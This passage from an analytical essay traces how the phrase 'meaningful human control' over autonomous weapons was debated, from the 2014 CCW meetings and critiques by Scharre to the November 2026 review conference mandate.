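Wareham records that Scharre spoke at the May 2014 meeting as an invited technical expert. He had earlier helped shape the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy. In July he objected that campaigners were discussing control without understanding how existing weapons work. He was criticizing ICRAC's demand for full awareness and a means of rapid suspension. ICRAC, not Article 36, had put this demand to the meeting on 14 May as part of its "minimum necessary standards for meaningful control". ICRAC also wanted somebody to take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely incidental effects.

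Many uncontroversial weapons would fail these standards. For example, a pilot may fire an air-to-air missile towards a point in space, where its seeker switches on and looks for a target. The pilot cannot recall the missile, and relies on tactics to make sure that only the intended aircraft are within the seeker's view when it switches on. Scharre argued that if such widely used weapons could not meet a standard, it almost certainly did not capture what was new about autonomous weapons.

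The argument holds against ICRAC's wording if "minimum" is read literally. ICRAC's chair, Sharkey, later partly conceded the point. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* calls this level of control "the ideal" and says that a lower one, in which an operator deliberates over targets that a computer suggests, could be acceptable. But Sharkey's conclusion still lists full awareness and the ability to abort among the "necessary conditions".

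Article 36 was less open to this objection, because it asked for enough information to predict a weapon's effects, not for full awareness. But in 2014 it wrote that a commander with a small area and a short time window should be able to suspend or cancel an attack "if necessary", which is hard to reconcile with a sensor-fused weapon that nobody can control after launch. In its more careful 2016 paper, Article 36 wrote that a means of intervention may be necessary for a system that operates over a longer period. That seems right, because a weapon that searches for six hours needs a recall button, while one that searches for 20 seconds hardly does.

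Scharre's test was whether a person selects the specific target or group of targets. By this test the American sensor-fused weapon is semi-autonomous, because the pilot sees a group of enemy vehicles and decides to attack it, though not which skeet hits which vehicle. Article 36 had described the same kind of weapon as one whose sensors and algorithms make the final determination. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Scharre added that the weapon would be selecting its own targets if someone launched it blindly into an area.

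### A standard drawn from existing practice

Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 paper replaced the objection with a proposal. They looked at how people control weapons in ground combat, air combat, air strikes, naval engagements and supervised missile defence, and identified three components:

- human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons;
- they have sufficient information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful;
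- designers have tested the weapon, and operators have the training, to ensure effective control over its use.

They held that a definition was impractical if it ruled out weapons that armed forces use today without controversy. Marsh, on the campaign's side of the debate, had argued that it is much harder to persuade states to give up weapons they have deployed than weapons that do not exist, and that a treaty might therefore have to exempt some systems.

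This standard probably could not exclude any weapon that an army would want. It excludes pressing a fire button blindly, but that is a way of using a weapon rather than a type of weapon. It also excludes weapons that have not been properly tested or that operators cannot control, though Horowitz and Scharre say that an uncontrollable weapon would already be difficult to use lawfully. The requirement of sufficient information could exclude more weapons, because a weapon might search so widely that no operator could have enough information. But Horowitz and Scharre define "enough" as whatever allows an informed decision about lawfulness, so the answer still depends on existing law.

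A standard derived from current weapons, and then checked by making sure it permits them, cannot show that anything is wrong with them. Article 36 also drew on existing practice, but it asked states to justify that practice and did not assume that their answers would be satisfactory. CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre's think tank, was open about the limits of its proposal. In its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), it told delegates that the components described control over weapons that are not autonomous, and it took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

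### The Harpy

The Harpy, an Israeli munition already in service in 2014, was autonomous even by Scharre's definition. It flies over a wide area, searches for enemy radars and dives into any that meet its criteria. Its manufacturer has advertised that it can loiter for many hours. Whoever launches it knows roughly where radars may be, but not which ones it will attack. Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

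Horowitz and Scharre did not include the Harpy among their examples, but it could probably meet their standard. An operator makes an informed decision to launch if they are trained, know how the weapon works, and have good reason to think that only military radars are transmitting in the area.

The weapon does less well on the area-and-time test. Its target description is narrow enough to exclude a school bus, but a radar may be mobile, and in several hours its crew can park it beside a hospital or an apartment block. The commander's information about the radar's surroundings would then be out of date, as in the bus example. Limiting the search to a few minutes over an empty stretch of coast would remove most of the difficulty without changing the sensor.

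Although Scharre is a critic, his account supports this reading. He wrote that the Harpy's seeker may work like the one in an ordinary anti-radar missile, which a person fires at a chosen radar. The Harpy differs in that it flies for longer, probably has a wider field of view and is intended by its owners for a different use. In the newer version, the Harop, a person selects the target.

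## How the phrase became the common term, and what states did with it

Article 36's request that governments explain how people control existing weapons got little response in Geneva. According to Wareham, Britain, France, Russia and the United States all treated the May 2014 meeting as a discussion of future weapons. But delegates from all sides of the debate used the phrase "meaningful human control" during the four-day meeting, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

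### The May 2014 meeting

Laura Boillot read out Article 36's four requests on 13 May, when non-governmental organisations spoke. She left out "sufficient" and "appropriate", which the paper offered as alternatives to "meaningful", but told delegates that the paper would be available at the back of the room. The next day Maya Brehm, a consultant to Article 36, explained the approach at a lunchtime side event on technical matters. Wareham reports that each of the campaign's four side events drew more than 100 delegates.

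Article 36 had only five people in Geneva, but they were part of a 40-person delegation from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign had been preparing for six months, meeting the French chair in December, holding a strategy meeting for 50 campaigners in London in February, and sending its members sample talking points in March. Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, writes that the principle of meaningful human control "became a central message, as suggested by Article 36". But the campaign asked for control over "targeting and attack decisions" without specifying individual attacks, on which Article 36 had based its legal argument.

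Governments put the phrase to a variety of uses, according to Wareham's summaries of their statements:

| State | Position in May 2014 |
|---|---|
| Austria | Weapons without meaningful human control contravene humanitarian law; states should freeze current programmes |
| Norway | An autonomous weapon is one that finds and attacks targets without any meaningful human control |
| Germany | Humans must keep such control over decisions of life and death, but the concept may be a guide and not a legal principle |
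| Argentina | The talks should focus on the concept, because the weapons do not exist yet and are hard to define |
| Switzerland | Nobody wants weapons without some genuine human control, but what would make it meaningful? |
| Netherlands | How could international law recognise the notion? |
| United Kingdom | It is committed to meaningful human control over all weapons |
| India | Human control is a "vague concept" that needs more discussion |
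| Pakistan | The "vague" notion is unacceptable as an alternative to a ban |
| United States | The phrase does not capture the full range of what people do in developing and using weapons |

Pakistan was one of five states that called for a ban, along with Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See. It feared that governments would settle for the phrase instead. Article 36 did not see the phrase as an alternative to a ban, since it wanted to ban exactly those weapons that lack meaningful human control. But Pakistan had some reason to worry. Article 36 had introduced the phrase in 2013 to criticise British policy, and a year later the British government endorsed it in a statement without supporting a ban.

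Wareham writes that "most nations that spoke" highlighted the importance of meaningful human control, and names ten. This probably overstates the support, since thirty countries spoke in the opening exchange alone and, in Wareham's summaries, two of the ten used other words. France spoke of permanent human control and Mexico of "a significant level of human control". Article 36 credited Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland with strong statements about control over individual attacks. Wareham's summaries do not mention individual attacks for any of the five, but they are short and may leave something out.

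Observers outside the campaign also noticed the phrase. The Arms Control Association's news report *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate* says many delegations endorsed the concept "as a prerequisite for any lethal weapon". Boulanin and Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, name Austria, Germany and Sweden as states that emphasised it. Their account of the May meeting gives the concept one sentence and devotes more space to disputes over definitions and legal responsibility.

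The chair, Simon-Michel, mentioned the phrase in two sentences of the draft report that delegates received on the last afternoon. He wrote that many interventions had stressed that the notion "could be useful to address the question of autonomy", and that other delegations thought it "requires further study in the context of the CCW". Delegates accepted the draft with minimal edits. Simon-Michel added the missing word "informal" to the title and four countries to the list of participants. The final report, CCW/MSP/2014/3, is dated 11 June. The first of the two sentences seems to have survived unchanged, because Article 36 quoted it from the chair's report in the same words in its *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014).

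In Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014), a member of the campaign called these two sentences evidence of an "emerging consensus". But Simon-Michel had also reported disagreement about whether the concept was ready to use, and no government had to approve his report. Germany's ambassador, Michael Biontino, who chaired the technical session, summed up the meeting more cautiously. He found a widespread understanding that some sort of human control should always remain, but no clear definition of what it should look like.

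### How much the paper contributed

The May paper cannot explain all of this. Norway, Switzerland and Canada had already referred to meaningful human control in their opening statements when Boillot announced that the paper would be at the back of the room. Governments usually write these statements in advance. Some delegates may have seen the paper online, but they could also have taken the phrase from Article 36's 2013 papers, the campaign's briefings or Heyns.

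Article 36 had no speaker on the expert panels, but people with more standing at the meeting were making similar arguments. Heyns, an invited expert, called meaningful human control a "useful starting concept for the stage of debate we are at". Asaro and Sharkey, both members of ICRAC, also sat on the panels and used the phrase.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the Geneva Conventions, had held its own meeting on autonomous weapons in March, attended by 21 states and 13 independent experts (ICRC, 2014). The ICRC passed on the highlights in its statement to the UN meeting, *Autonomous weapons* (2014). According to Wareham, these included the importance of human control over selecting and attacking targets. Ireland told delegates that this focus "seems sensible". The ICRC later suggested that states examine current weapons to see how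 people understand and apply meaningful human control in practice. Article 36 had made a similar request, but governments were more used to hearing from the ICRC on the law of war.

The strongest independent support for Article 36's influence concerns its work as a whole. In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini note that early documents on autonomous weapons already referred to human control, but they credit Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the discussion through a series of reports and policy papers from 2013 onwards. The May 2014 paper was an update in this series, and Wareham lists it among the campaign's materials as an "updated Memo to CCW Delegates".

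Governments would probably have discussed human control anyway, given what Heyns and the Red Cross were saying. Article 36's more distinctive contributions were the word "meaningful", the demand for a legal requirement and the link to individual attacks. Only the word "meaningful" spread widely in 2014, and it had not become the settled term by November, when Article 36 noted that states were also speaking of "adequate" and "sufficient" control and of human judgement.

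### Why governments could agree on it

In a working paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) gave three reasons why states took an interest in the phrase. It was easy to understand, its ambiguity helped people talk to each other, and it let states avoid having to distinguish autonomous weapons from merely automated ones.

The third reason mattered a great deal in May 2014 because delegates could not agree on a definition, or even on whether to look for one. France and the United States thought a definition was premature, while Austria and Germany wanted something more substantive. Sweden said that automation and autonomy lie on a continuum, which made it hard to say where an autonomous weapon begins. Belarus added that "man in the loop" was difficult to translate into Russian. Even a delegate who thought the weapons were decades away could say that people ought to control them.

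The ambiguity also let governments keep their existing policies. Austria, which wanted a freeze on development, and Britain, which saw no need for a new treaty, could both support meaningful human control. Roff and Moyes acknowledged the ambiguity in 2016, writing that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to define the concept together. On that view, states could agree on the phrase and still have most of its meaning to negotiate. The positions governments took in Geneva suggest that the vagueness Crootof and others objected to was a large part of the phrase's appeal.

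The phrase was specific enough to worry some people. Matthew Waxman, a Columbia University law professor who addressed the meeting, warned that the concept could cast doubt on many existing systems. Scharre made a similar objection two months later.

### Human control and human judgment

The United States preferred the wording of its 2012 directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Department of Defense kept when it revised the directive in January 2023. This wording differs from Article 36's "meaningful human control" in substance as well as tone.

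The first difference is when the human acts. American delegates said in 2014 that their policy covered the development, fielding and use of a weapon, including the decision to deploy it in particular circumstances. They objected that "meaningful human control" did not capture this full range. Article 36 was concerned with what the people responsible for a particular attack understood and could decide. If engineers had tested a weapon thoroughly and a senior officer had approved it for a type of mission, an American official could count their judgment towards the appropriate level. Article 36 would not consider that enough if the commander of the attack could not predict what the weapon would hit.

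Second, "appropriate" makes the amount of judgment depend on the weapon and the situation. The formula sets no minimum, whereas Article 36 wanted a legal threshold.

This stemmed from a disagreement about what machines do. The American delegation insisted that weapons do not make decisions, because people set the criteria and the machine compares what its sensors detect with them. Article 36 described proxy indicators in much the same way but drew the opposite conclusion, that setting the criteria in advance is not enough.

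In practice the two standards could permit the same attack. A pilot who knows an area and releases a sensor-fused weapon over a column of tanks would probably satisfy both. They are more likely to lead to different judgments about a weapon that spends hours searching for targets, however carefully people designed and approved it.

### The wording from 2018 to September 2026

From 2017 a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over the talks from the informal meetings. It still worked by consensus.

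In August 2018 the group adopted a set of possible guiding principles. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, singles out the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force, and says this is "exactly where international consensus ends". Responsibility is a weaker demand than control, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon whose actions nobody could foresee or stop. Article 36 had treated accountability as only one of its requirements.

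In November 2019, CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles that do not include the phrase "meaningful human control". The principles kept human responsibility and added "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. This wording is close to the argument American delegates had made in 2014, and it does not require anyone to judge each attack.

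The members gave the experts a more specific task in 2023. According to the United Nations (2025), the group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. By March 2026 the draft under discussion proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. This combined the American terms "appropriate" and "judgment" with "control", the noun that Article 36 preferred. Article 36 had itself offered "appropriate" and "human judgement" as alternatives in 2014.

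The draft, however, gave the control a different purpose, which was to ensure that weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention comply with humanitarian law. That is narrower than Nash's claim that human moral reasoning is necessary in its own right. It also leaves open whether a state may use a weapon without such control if the state can show compliance some other way. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation tried to close that gap early in 2026 by arguing that states should prohibit systems that do not allow for meaningful human control or the draft's equivalent.

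Negotiators worked on the text until the last day of the final session. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat In den Bosch, later told the committee preparing the review conference that the experts had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey's delegate expected the set of elements to provide a "solid basis" for further work, according to the United Nations transcript of the group's closing discussion. Løvold (2026) was much less satisfied, calling the report "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes a newsletter on the laws of war and clearly favours a treaty, but the consensus rule did give Russia and the United States the means to weaken the text.

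### The review conference of November 2026

The group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's review conference in November had to decide what came next. Campaigners hoped for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In August the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026), counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members. By November nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report excerpted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The CCW then had 128 members, and the United States was among those opposed.

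Russia was the more obstructive of the two during the week. It blocked the agenda on the Monday, Løvold reports, and on the Friday its tactics were in the headline of Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). Delegates had begun with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold describes how the wording changed as supporters of a treaty tried to keep Russia and the United States on board:

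1. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon a new text offered negotiations on a "framework protocol", an expression that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
3. At about two on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
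4. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced the verb and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News under the same title (2026) found "no firm commitment" to rein in the weapons.

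The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward. The ministry had reason to present it well, because a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had chaired the conference, but the new mandate does go further. States are now to draft the instrument itself, whereas under the 2023 mandate experts were only to produce elements of it. States have not settled whether the instrument will be legally binding.

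The agreed formula does not mention human control. The words "prohibitions and restrictions" did not mention it either, but they would have directed negotiators to consider banning some weapons, which is how Article 36 wanted to enforce the principle. Supporters of human control now have to get it into the instrument during the drafting.

An earlier dispute that week shows how hard this could be. Delegates had argued over whether a new protocol should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Article 36 has always held that existing law implies a duty of human control, and on that view a protocol could codify the duty. But American delegates said in 2014 that they did not see how customary principles of humanitarian law would prohibit autonomy in weapons. If governments cannot agree that the duty already exists, they will have to accept it as a new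 rule, which any of them can refuse.
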